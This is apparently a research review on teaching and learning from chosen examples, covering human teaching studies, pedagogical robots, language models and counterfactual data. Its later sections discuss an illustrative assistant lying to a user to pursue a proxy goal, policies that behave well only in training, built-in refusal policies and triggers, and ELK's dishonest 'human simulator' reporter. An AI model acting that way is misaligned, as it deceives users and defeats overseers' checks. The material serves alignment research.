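To find out what literal algorithms might be missing, Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, asked 40 people online to teach four regular expressions, which are patterns that a string of characters either matches or doesn't. The rules were "at least three a's and nothing else", "exactly five digits", "ends in s" and "begins with [ and ends with ]". For each rule, people wrote strings that would help a friend learn it and labelled them as matching or not. The 39 people included in the analysis gave between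 1 and 13 examples per rule, and about 6.6% of the labels were wrong.

Their choices were far from independent random draws. Many negative examples were near misses that people seemed to have made by editing a positive one, such as by changing 12345 to 1234. Grouping strings within two edits of each other gave an average of 3.27 groups per set, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The first string was positive in 102 groups and negative in 28.

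Ouyang and Frank then built a literal learner and a pedagogical learner. The literal learner favors rules that fit the labels and are short to write. The pedagogical learner scores each rule by how likely a teacher would be to give these examples if that rule were correct, assuming the teacher wanted the literal learner to succeed and preferred to give few, short strings. Each learner chose among the correct rule and two similar ones. For "exactly five digits", the alternatives were "any five characters" and "any string of digits".

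One person taught this rule with 01234, 00000 and 58432, all labelled positive. These examples fit all three rules, so the literal learner can choose between the rules only by its preference for short ones. A pedagogical learner can also reason that a teacher who meant "any string of digits" would probably have varied the length, and that one who meant "any five characters" would probably have included a letter.

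The pedagogical learner generally did better than the literal learner on the sets that people had written. Its advantage depended on how sharply it expected teachers to favour the best examples and on how much the literal learner tolerated labelling errors. In one of the most favourable cases, the pedagogical learner's accuracy was 0.8 and the literal learner's was 0.25. At worst the two were equally accurate, as when the pedagogical learner assumed a sharpness of 1. Ouyang and Frank suggest that human teachers may favour the best examples more sharply than that.

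This demonstration is small, with only three rules to choose from each time. When the researchers gave the same examples to people, some came up with rules that neither learner could consider, such as "the digits must increase". The number of possible example sets is enormous, so the pedagogical learner's imagined teacher chose only among sets that people had written, and this help would be hard to provide elsewhere. Even with it, the pedagogical learner has to simulate a teacher who simulates a literal learner on each set. If that literal learner were a large neural network, every simulation could require a training run.

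### Robots with 35 goals

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, compared teachers and learners in a simulation where robots arrange three blocks. The 35 goals include stacks, pyramids and particular blocks lying close together. Suppose the red and green blocks are side by side, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue close to green. Moving the blue block over to the other two would also fit the goal of having blue close to red. A better demonstration moves the green block to the blue one, away from the red.

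One teacher, called naive, earned reward only for reaching its goals. The other, called pedagogical, also earned a bonus whenever it could work out its own goal from its movements. The researchers tested both in 500 situations where the same movements could satisfy two different goals. The naive teacher's demonstrations of the two goals were ambiguous 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher's.

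Before practising a demonstration, each learner had to infer its goal by finding the one that would have made the learner's own policy most likely to produce those movements. The teacher told the learner whether it was right. A "pragmatic" learner, unlike a literal one, also earned a bonus when it could recognise its own goal from its own movements. The combined score in the table is the share of goals inferred correctly multiplied by the share reached.

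| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Combined score, 100 per goal | Combined score, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 31% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 50% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, better demonstrations doubled the literal learner's score, although it had no model of teaching. Ho and colleagues likewise found that a standard IRL algorithm learned more from showing than from doing. With 1,000 demonstrations, the choices of teacher and learner both mattered much less.

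The pragmatic learner's large advantage at 100 demonstrations is weaker evidence for pedagogical learning than it looks. This learner had no model of the teacher and didn't infer why a demonstration had been chosen. Its bonus made it better at inferring goals from movements in general, which is why it gained so much even from a teacher whose demonstrations weren't chosen to be clear. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues leave adding a model of the teacher to future work.

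### What a trusting learner misses

A learner who assumes that a helpful teacher chose the examples will also draw conclusions from what the teacher left out. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 85 preschool children and an unfamiliar toy made of coloured pipes. The toy had four hidden functions: a tube that squeaked when pulled, a light, a pad that played notes and a mirror.

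With one group, an adult announced that she would show how the toy worked, pulled the tube to make it squeak, and said, "This is how my toy works!" A second group saw the same demonstration, but the adult then broke off because she had forgotten to do something. With a third group, she pretended that she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. The fourth group saw no demonstration. The adult then encouraged all the children to play and find out how the toy worked.

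Children in the first group found an average of 0.72 of the three other functions, compared with 1.15 to 1.3 in the other groups. They tried 4 kinds of action, while the other groups tried 5.3 to 6.2. They played for two minutes, compared with about three in the interrupted group, and spent 68% of their time on the squeaking tube, compared with 53% in the interrupted group and 38% in the group that saw the accident.

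The interrupted group is the most useful comparison because it received the same introduction and demonstration as the first group. Children who saw the interruption had no reason to think that the adult had finished. In the first group, a child could reasonably conclude that a helpful adult had nothing else to show, even though the adult had not shown everything.

In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing the adult teach another adult. Bonawitz and colleagues had predicted this, because what a teacher shows depends on what the pupil already knows, and another child probably knows about as much as the listener.

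*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) found that an adult's teaching signals did not restrict preschoolers' later exploration if the adult let them discover how a toy worked instead of demonstrating it. This fits the same account, since without a demonstration the adult has not chosen any evidence for the children to draw conclusions from.

A pedagogical learner could protect itself by judging the teacher. In *Not by number alone*, Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues showed 1,024 adults cartoons about a gadget with four functions, two of which (telling the time and reporting the weather) were more useful than the others. When a teacher showed two functions, people rated his teaching higher if those were all he knew than if he knew all four. If he knew all four, they rated him higher for showing the two useful ones. But these people had seen every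 function and which ones the teacher discovered. The children with the toy didn't know that the adult had left anything out, and a machine that learns from demonstrations often won't know either.

### Four pairings of person and robot

A robot that learns from people may not know whether they are trying to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse to mistake someone who is just doing a task for a teacher, or to mistake a teacher for someone who is just doing the task. A literal person pursues the goal, and a literal robot assumes that it is learning from such a person. A pedagogical person acts so that a literal robot will learn the goal, and a pedagogical robot assumes that it is learning from a pedagogical person.

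In their example, a robot watches someone cross a park and tries to learn from the route whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogical person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass isn't allowed, both kinds of person use the pavement.

Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely, and the robot sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot gives "grass is allowed" a probability of 1/3. A pedagogical robot gives it zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. The table shows the average squared error in the robot's belief for each pairing.

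| Person | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | Pedagogical | 0 |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 0.056 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pedagogical | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings never come out in a different order, apart from ties, in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Let U(H, R) be the payoff for person H and robot R, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogical. The pedagogical robot is by definition the best partner for the pedagogical person, so U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀). The pedagogical person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would, so U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀). Finally, the literal robot is the best partner for the literal person, so U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁). Therefore

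U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is thus never better than the opposite mistake, and usually worse. But which robot to build also depends on how many people teach. In the park, the pedagogical robot gains 0.056 with each pedagogical person and loses 0.083 with each literal one, so it is better only if more than 60% of people are teaching.

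The researchers then tested the four pairings on demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, in which a robot has to identify the true reward among eight. As the theory predicts, the pedagogical robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But even with people who were teaching, the pedagogical robot did slightly worse than the literal one, although the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers replaced the people with simulations that exactly followed the model of a pedagogical person, the pedagogical robot did better, as expected.

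Part of the explanation is that people who were asked to teach didn't always do so. The pedagogical model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mix of people, the pedagogical robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogical robot was still ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways that lowered its accuracy more than the literal robot's.

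Giving the pedagogical robot a more accurate model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. In their example, people with goal A take action 1 twice and action 2 once, and people with goal B take action 2 twice and action 3 four times. Under an accurate model, action 2 is equally likely for either goal, so a robot that observes it has no reason to favour one. An inaccurate model that makes action 2 twice as likely under B leads the robot to favour B, which is right in two of the three cases. The inaccurate model does better because its error offsets the robot's starting assumption that the goals are equally common, when B is twice as common in the data.

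These results are less favourable to pedagogical learning than those of Ouyang and Frank. Their imagined teacher could choose only among examples that people had written, which may have made it behave more like a person than a teacher defined by a formula would. Ouyang and Frank also expect labelling errors to especially harm a learner that trusts its teacher, though they did not test this. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, perhaps by keeping them simple, instead of making them reason about their teachers.

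### Language models reading examples in a prompt

A training process that ignores why its examples were chosen may still produce a model that reasons about teachers. Language models learn from text that includes lessons, textbooks and conversations, so they could have learned to infer why someone chose the examples in a prompt.

The learner must at least have some sensitivity to how the examples arose. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) told five models that a computer program had produced certain numbers or cities and asked whether it would also produce others. If the numbers are 93, 43, 83 and 53, people favour "ends in 3" over "odd", as the size principle predicts. Without further help, most of the models showed no such preference. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the questions about numbers, compared with 24% for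 people. When the prompt listed each number's properties, such as being odd or a perfect square, GPT-4o behaved much as people do, but the other models improved less consistently.

Results for o1-mini, another older model, suggest the opposite. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, its answers were hardest to explain without the preference for small hypotheses. Given a single number, it rarely accepted any others, as would a learner that always picks the smallest hypothesis that fits.

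Newer models can still differ from people. *CogGym* (2026) reports that, given the examples 15, 39 and 35, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 all judged 41 a likely next number in each of ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. Only 18% of people agreed. Under strong sampling, these three examples favour "between 15 and 39" over "odd numbers below 100" by a factor of eight, though a strong enough initial preference for arithmetical rules could outweigh that. This case is weak evidence of how the models usually behave, because the researchers picked it for its large gap and only 11 people had answered the question.

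None of these experiments mentioned a teacher, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, varied the intentions behind a message. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a picture, then saw another player's number and could revise their answer. The models moved less towards that number when the other player gave it as deliberate advice than when the models had secretly seen the player's real answer. They also moved more when the players shared a reward than when they were competing. In a more realistic test with 300 sponsored advertisements, the language models' judgments correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with those of a rational model.

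This is good evidence that models can take a source's motives into account, at least in simple settings. But it concerns whether to believe a claim, whereas a pedagogical learner believes the examples and asks what the teacher would have shown if another rule were true. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Skepticism* that their method improves models' reasoning about pedagogical intent. The study is weak evidence here because its tasks are largely those of Wu and colleagues, with translation lessons in place of dots and advertisements, and several of its references are broken or irrelevant.

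Most of the language models that Harootonian and colleagues tested chose what to teach roughly as an ideal teacher would, but this doesn't show that they would interpret a lesson in the same way. A direct test, similar to Shafto and colleagues' widget experiment, would give a model the same examples twice, presented once as a knowledgeable teacher's choices and once as random draws, and compare how it generalised. No published study appears to have done this with current language models.

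### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning makes this kind of inference harder. A model processes all the examples in a prompt together, but in fine-tuning it usually processes each conversation separately, and each one changes the parameters slightly. It is hard to see how the model could then detect what the whole set leaves out unless someone told it.

The closest evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which an added instruction changes what a model learns from the same responses. The instruction explains why the assistant responded as it did, but not why the developer chose that conversation over others. Researchers could test for pedagogical learning by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same conversations and telling only one copy that a teacher had selected the conversations to convey a rule.

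Some results that look like pedagogical learning have a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning on "Python 4" code made models less likely to follow rules that the code never used, as if they had made the same inference as the children with the toy. But imitating the code could have had this effect whether or not a teacher had chosen the code.

Reasoning about the teacher also would not have prevented every known failure. Gemini learned to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?" from conversations in which every request was vague. Whether the teacher meant "always ask" or "ask only when the request is vague", it would have been equally useful to include a clear request, followed by a question under the first rule or an answer under the second. So the absence of clear requests is not evidence for either rule, even to a learner that trusts its teacher completely.

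## Whether teachers know which wrong interpretations to rule out

The developers who taught Gemini when to ask for clarification left clear requests out of their examples, presumably because it hadn't occurred to them that the model might learn to ask every time. A few conversations with clear requests would have counted against that rule. They would have been easy to write, but thinking of the wrong rule was hard. Set cover and similar machine teaching methods start from a list of wrong hypotheses, and for a real learner somebody has to come up with that list.

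### Why people start with clear cases

The best way to teach a threshold to a learner that discards contradicted hypotheses is to show it two examples, one just on each side of the threshold. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, tested whether people do this. They asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants first laid out photographs of everyday objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labelled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then held up cards for the robot one at a time, using as few as they thought necessary. The participants didn't know that the robot learned nothing and only followed movement with its gaze.

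Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable and six with the least graspable. Nobody began near the boundary. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples. People used about eight cards on average, although two would have been enough in theory. Fourteen people started with contrasting objects and generally moved inwards from both ends of the scale, and another fourteen mostly worked along the scale in one direction. The other three, all from the group that could speak freely to the robot, showed only graspable objects and explained why each one was graspable. Khan and colleagues suspect that these three felt they had already stated the rule and so didn't need negative examples.

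Starting with clear cases makes sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. A toothbrush differs from a wardrobe in size, but also in colour, material and price. In the researchers' model, each object has d features, each a random number between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on whether the first feature is above 1/2. The learner considers one feature at a time and picks at random among the thresholds that fit its examples. Suppose the teacher has shown a positive example whose first feature is a and a negative one whose first feature is b. The thresholds on the relevant feature that still fit lie in an interval of length a − b. If c is the total length of the matching intervals on the irrelevant features, the learner's expected error is

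[(1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)].

With ten features, c averages 3. If the teacher picks two examples at the boundary, a − b is almost zero, so the learner will almost certainly settle on an irrelevant feature and be wrong half the time. The error is lowest, at about 44%, when a is 0.94 and b is 0.06. Examples this far apart leave many inaccurate thresholds possible on the relevant feature, but all of them are better than a threshold on an irrelevant one. If there are no irrelevant features, c is zero and examples at the boundary are best.

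As examples accumulate, an irrelevant feature becomes less likely to separate the positive examples from the negative ones. After four positive and four negative examples, c averages about 0.03, and the best positions for the latest pair are about 0.61 and 0.39. The ideal teacher therefore moves gradually towards the boundary, as many of the participants did.

A teacher can follow this strategy without knowing which irrelevant features the learner might notice, because chance variation in those features will rule them out. But it works only if those features vary independently of the label. If all the graspable objects in the pack, and no others, had been red, no order of cards would have ruled out "red".

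The evidence that people teach this way for this reason is indirect. The researchers built the model to explain what they had already seen, and it doesn't account for the people who worked along the scale in one direction. It does fit the results of the rectangle game that Shafto and colleagues used, in which examples differed only in position and teachers placed them close to the boundary.

### Giving teachers instructions

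Even when people can see every feature that a learner uses, they rarely choose the best examples. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, asked people online to teach a simulated robot about cartoon faces with 8 or 16 features, each with two settings. An "angry face" had brows with raised outer ends and a turned-down mouth, whatever its other features. The best lesson for this concept is two angry faces that differ in every irrelevant feature, followed by two faces that each have one relevant feature wrong. The robot kept track of every rule that fitted its examples and classified a face only if all those rules gave the same answer.

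Of the 80 people who taught without guidance, 17 eventually gave enough examples to identify the rule, and only one did so with the smallest possible number. A common strategy was to change one feature at a time. That might help a human learner who can't keep track of several changes, but it wasted examples on this robot.

Another 80 people received step-by-step instructions for building the best lesson. Of these, 41 identified the rule for the robot, 17 of them with the fewest possible examples. After as many examples as an ideal teacher would need, the robot could classify 82% of all possible faces, compared with 39% without guidance. People didn't always notice when they departed from the instructions. Although 57 reported no problems, only 17 had followed them perfectly. In a second experiment, more general advice to vary the positive examples and make the negative ones near misses also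 helped, though less.

A third experiment used photographs of polar bears and other animals, and a learner that compared only the colours in different parts of each picture. The researchers advised half of the 40 participants to include animals that were easy to confuse with polar bears. These participants chose more photographs of other animals in snow and more of seals against blue water, a background that several of the polar bear photographs shared. A different animal in snow is a separating example for "polar bear" and "snowy scene", so the advice led people to rule out a likely proxy.

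They also often chose a picture of a panda, even though the instructions had told everyone that the robot went by colour. People find pandas similar to polar bears, but the panda was not a borderline case in the colours this learner used. Showing an unnecessary panda does little harm. It is more worrying when a learner relies on a feature that people don't notice, because people are then unlikely to choose examples that rule it out.

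Training can also improve how people label examples. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, had 20 people score eight movements of a robot arm, from which the arm learned to reach a point. Ten practised with the ideal score shown next to their own, and the other ten practised without it. The error in the arm's path fell by 89% for the first group and did not fall significantly for the second. On a new task, reaching a line, the first group's scores were 64% closer to the ideal. The arm also performed 70% better on this task, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

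This experiment gives little evidence about whether people can anticipate misunderstandings, because the researchers chose the movements and participants only scored them. Participants were also partly learning a convention they could hardly have guessed. The ideal score did not depend on a movement's direction and was lower for large movements, so in one exercise a large movement that reached the target received the lowest score. The training could correct participants' scores only because a computer already had the ideal ones.

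### Hypotheses that teachers overlook

In the task with the cartoon faces, the screen listed every feature, so nobody had to guess what the learner might be considering. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) removed that help in *When teaching breaks down*. They used a machine that lit up when two of five blocks, B and E, were on top of it. Twenty people who knew this chose examples for learners who didn't. On average, these teachers gave 8.2 examples and rated their confidence that a learner would succeed at 6.05 out of 7. The researchers showed each set of examples to ten learners. Only 52% of the 200 learners described the rule correctly.

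Among the others, 42 named the wrong combination of blocks and 45 gave the wrong kind of explanation. Some thought the distance between the blocks mattered, or that their letters had to spell an English word. A teacher who knows the machine needs B and E has little reason to think about spelling.

To find out whether the examples themselves were poor, the researchers gave them to a simulated ideal learner. When it considered only the 30 hypotheses with one or two blocks, it identified the correct rule from 15 of the 20 sets. When it also considered rules such as "B together with either C or E", making 120 hypotheses, it succeeded with only 5 sets. Most teachers had therefore given good examples for a learner with few hypotheses, but not for one with more. The learner assumed that a teacher had chosen the examples, but this made little difference. Without that assumption, it needed about one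 more example on average, and with 120 hypotheses it failed on most sets either way.

The researchers then showed the same examples to 200 new learners, who had first seen how two similar machines worked. This time 75% described the rule correctly. The number who gave the wrong kind of explanation fell from 45 to 7, but the number who named the wrong combination hardly changed, at 39. Narrowing what learners consider can therefore prevent mistakes that teachers haven't foreseen. Midtraining language models on a developer's reasons is meant to do something similar. However, the experiment may exaggerate the benefit, because one of the introductory machines needed three blocks at once, which hinted that the new machine might need a combination too.

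### Language models as teachers

Language models might think of misunderstandings that people miss, but the available evidence comes from a task that sets out the possible misunderstandings in advance. Harootonian and colleagues gave models from 2025 and earlier a map task in which the teacher reveals one link that the learner may not know. In one example from the instructions, the learner takes a route worth 4 points, although a different last link would have brought the total to 6. A learner who knew that link would have used it, so the teacher can infer that the learner doesn't know it, and should reveal it.

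The ideal teacher applies this reasoning to every link. It gives link x the score

U(x) = Σ P(T | route) × [V(T with x added) − V(T)],

where the sum runs over every set of links T that the learner might know, and V(T) is the most points the learner could earn using those links.

The researchers compared this ideal teacher with several simpler ones. One treated all sets of links that made the route possible as equally likely, even if the learner would have had a better option. Another ignored the route. Others had no model of the learner and favoured links between stops with many points, links near the bottom of the map, or links that appeared in high-scoring routes. The ideal teacher fitted most language models best, but the results were more mixed for o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The maps that were hard for people were also hard for most models.

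Marking links that the learner might not know helped people teach but didn't reliably help the models. The researchers had some models instead mark three links to the stops with the most points. This made several of them worse at teaching afterwards on maps where simply following the points led to poor advice.

Harootonian and colleagues suggest that people often avoid reasoning about a learner because it takes effort, and that marking links makes it easier. Language models may not be limited by effort in the same way. They may also treat the marking as a separate task and make little use of it when choosing what to teach. Neither explanation has direct experimental support yet.

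A model might also match the ideal teacher just by learning which links usually make good advice. Even if the models do reason about learners, the results don't show that they could anticipate an unfamiliar misunderstanding. Choosing the most useful correction from a list of links is very different from realising that someone might think the blocks have to spell a word.

### Texts edited to change the label

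In ordinary machine learning, the closest equivalent to a teacher's near miss is a text that someone has edited just enough to change its correct label. Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tested this with pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A model can often guess the answer without the first sentence. For example, if people who write contradictions tend to use words such as "nobody", a model can learn to associate those words with contradiction. A network given only the second sentences reached 69% accuracy, about twice that of random guessing among the three labels.

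If an editor rewrites only the first sentence to change the label, the same second sentence appears with two labels, and a model that reads only the second sentence can't get both right. When the researchers retrained the network on data that included edited pairs, its accuracy fell to 44% because the shortcut had become much less useful.

They also trained a model on both sentences, with and without edited pairs:

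| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 ordinary pairs | 72.2% | 49.6% |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 1,670 ordinary and 6,600 edited pairs | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 64.3% |

The model trained with 6,600 edits did better on edited pairs than one trained on half a million ordinary pairs, but much worse on ordinary pairs. The comparison on edited pairs favours the edits because the test pairs came from the same editing process. The benefit was narrow even within that process. A model trained only on pairs with edited first sentences scored 66.3% on new pairs of that kind, but 50.1% on pairs with edited second sentences.

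A stricter test is whether edited pairs help models handle text from other sources. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding them helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. They could also make models less robust on difficult test cases. The improvement coincided with a greater variety of word sequences in the data, so variety may have mattered more than the careful choice of edits. According to the paper, edited texts are still useful for testing models, where experts can target known weaknesses.

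Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), attribute the limited benefit of such data to edits that cover too few of the relevant features. Suppose a film review calls the acting "wonderful" and mentions that the audience stood and cheered. An editor who wants to make it negative may change "wonderful" to "dreadful" and leave the cheering in. A model trained on the pair correctly learns that "wonderful" matters, but it also learns to ignore the cheering, a useful clue, because it appears in both the positive and the negative review.

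Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, also found minimal edits too simplistic. They used a language model to write variations that changed more of the text. In some settings, these variations improved the classification of reviews as positive or negative more than human edits did.

By 2025, language models were doing more of this work, including some of the search for proxies. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds two-word phrases that are unusually common with one label, then uses a language model to rewrite the first sentences of pairs containing those phrases, so that each phrase appears with conflicting labels. This can reveal unsuspected proxies, but only if they are two-word phrases. *CoBA* (2025) addresses several biases at once by breaking a text into simple statements of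 how things are related and changing those statements. It reports that data made to correct a single model may not help others, but that the data it produces works across various models.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to make reward models rely less on proxies without naming those proxies. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and they might learn to score long answers higher if the better answers in their data are usually longer. The method uses a language model to write pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality that should matter, such as accuracy. Making an answer more accurate may also make it longer, so the method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither response answers the new question, so the reward model learns not to give credit for length or any other remaining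 difference.

Developers using this method need to know which qualities should count, but they don't have to list everything that shouldn't. But the ties could teach the wrong lesson if one answer is clearer or more polite and the developers want to reward that quality on every question.

### Finding rival hypotheses by disagreement

In 2022, Lee, Yao and Finn proposed a more general method, which trains several models that all fit the labelled examples but disagree on unlabelled ones. The method can then select examples on which the models disagree for a person to label. Suppose every polar bear in a set of training photographs is on snow and no other animal is. One model might learn to recognise the bear and another the snow. They would disagree about a photograph of a seal on snow, and a person who labelled it "not a polar bear" would rule out the snow model, even if they had never suspected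 that a model might rely on snow.

Photographs on which the two models disagree may be rare, but comparing the models' answers finds them before anyone labels them, so one label is enough to choose between the models. With more models, each label rules out half of them if the photograph splits them evenly, so choosing among 16 takes four labels. If the labels are used only to choose among models that have already finished training, ordinary examples can't outweigh them. Ordinary examples did outweigh the useful ones when maze agents were trained, and the agents kept following a proxy despite meeting thousands of mazes that distinguished it from the intended goal.

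The method has to encourage disagreement because training several models doesn't guarantee it. The fifty image classifiers that D'Amour and Heller described differed considerably on altered images, but Langosco and colleagues' agents made the same mistake with different random seeds. If all the models learn the same proxy, they will agree even where it gives the wrong answer, and nobody will know to check those cases. If they learn different proxies, the labels may contradict every model, which reveals a problem but doesn't provide a correct model.

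Like the regret-maximizing adversary, this method doesn't need a list of wrong hypotheses. The adversary relies on a reward that someone defined in advance, whereas here a person can look at the unusual case before labelling it. That is an advantage as long as the person can tell the right answer. The unlabelled photographs must also include other animals on snow or polar bears off it. Otherwise, the bear model and the snow model will agree on every photograph.

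## Ambiguities that no available example can settle

A labelled photograph of a seal on snow can correct a classifier that relies on snow. This works only because such photographs exist, people can recognise a seal, and training rewards the classifier for matching a correct label. If any of these conditions fails, a developer may know which wrong hypothesis to worry about and still be unable to rule it out.

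### Situations that training cannot produce

Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually met her friends in restaurants, so its training fitted two goals, "arrange meetings where she prefers" and "arrange meetings in restaurants". During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and an assistant with the second goal tries to talk her out of it by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Its developers could have included requests for video calls in its training if they had thought of them, but they could not have varied some of the other fixed features Shah and colleagues list, such as the absence of a major world war.

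If a rule fits the training data, changing what it does in a situation that never occurs in training produces a different rule that fits equally well. With ten such situations and two possible actions in each, 1,024 rules behave identically throughout training.

Most of these rules are so arbitrary that a learner is unlikely to adopt them. The worrying ones depend on whether the system is being trained, as in the earlier case of a system that behaves well only while it believes it is in training. Developers can make training resemble ordinary use, but this helps only if the system can't tell the difference.

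In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) studied what training does to a language model that already contains rules of this kind. In their simplest experiment, each multiple-choice question carried one of two labels. One policy answered questions with the first label and refused those with the second, and the other policy did the reverse. Supervised fine-tuning produced a model that followed each policy about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers, using only questions with the first label. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on questions with the second label fell from 40% to zero. The questions were otherwise identical, and nothing in this training penalised answering those with the second label. The model had shifted to the policy that earned more reward, which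 also refused questions with the second label.

The same thing happened with six labels and twenty policies, each answering questions under three of the labels. In another version, the labels were the years 2024 to 2027, and the policies stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on questions from 2025 and then from 2026 fixed each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. Barzdukas and colleagues use this to illustrate how a developer who keeps retraining a system on recent tasks might never catch up. However, none of the three policies answered questions from 2027, so training could not have selected one that did.

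Their mathematical model shows what happens when policies tie. A model follows policy i with weight wᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(ηᵢ). If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ and the whole mixture earns R, gradient ascent raises ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Training gradually reduces the weight of policies that earn less than the best one. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one with more weight at the start grows faster. In an invented example, the intended policy starts with a weight of 20%, a policy that behaves well only in training has 30%, and a useless policy has 50%. The first two earn 1 and the useless one earns 0. By the time the useless policy has fallen to 1%, the intended policy has 17% and the one that behaves well only in training has 82%. If the intended policy had started ahead, it would have gained in the same way. Training on examples that fit both policies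 can therefore strengthen an initial preference even though the examples contain no evidence for it.

These experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how often they arise naturally, because the researchers built the policies into the models and marked the situations with obvious labels. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also teach a model an arbitrary trigger, but there too the researchers set up the condition, an opening phrase that affected how harmful the model's answers were.

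### Answers that the teacher cannot check

Sometimes developers can produce a situation that would distinguish the possible interpretations, but don't know the right answer in it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an AI system that operates a building where someone keeps a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

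To predict what a tampered camera will show, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore want to add a "reporter", a part of the network that uses the system's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it on scenes people fully understand and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes people don't.

Two very different reporters would have the same loss in this training, because both give the right answer whenever people would. A direct translator puts what the system represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe. The two disagree when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, but people would label that scene incorrectly.

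Staging the theft only partly solves this problem. An engineer who secretly replaces the diamond knows the right answer, so the example can rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But it can't rule out a reporter that simulates a well-informed engineer. That would require a theft that deceives even the developers' best-informed engineer, and the developers couldn't label such a theft.

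Labelling mistakes can make training favour a human simulator over an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator can reproduce people's mistakes, which gives it a lower training loss. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* distinguishes unpredictable mistakes from ones the system can learn. If a reviewer mislabels 10% of programs at random, the best guess about the reviewer's label is still the truth. But if the reviewer always misses a certain kind of bug, a system that recognises the bug gets more reward by calling the program correct. The paper proves that when evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every system that maximises the training reward is dishonest.

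### The impossibility result

The same paper also covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training. It calls a training environment ambiguous between an intended goal U and another goal Ũ if the same policies are best for both under every distribution of situations available for training:

Best(U, σ) = Best(Ũ, σ) for every σ in S.

Here σ is a distribution and S is the set of distributions that developers can train on. The paper calls this goal-environment ambiguity. The two goals diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly on U.

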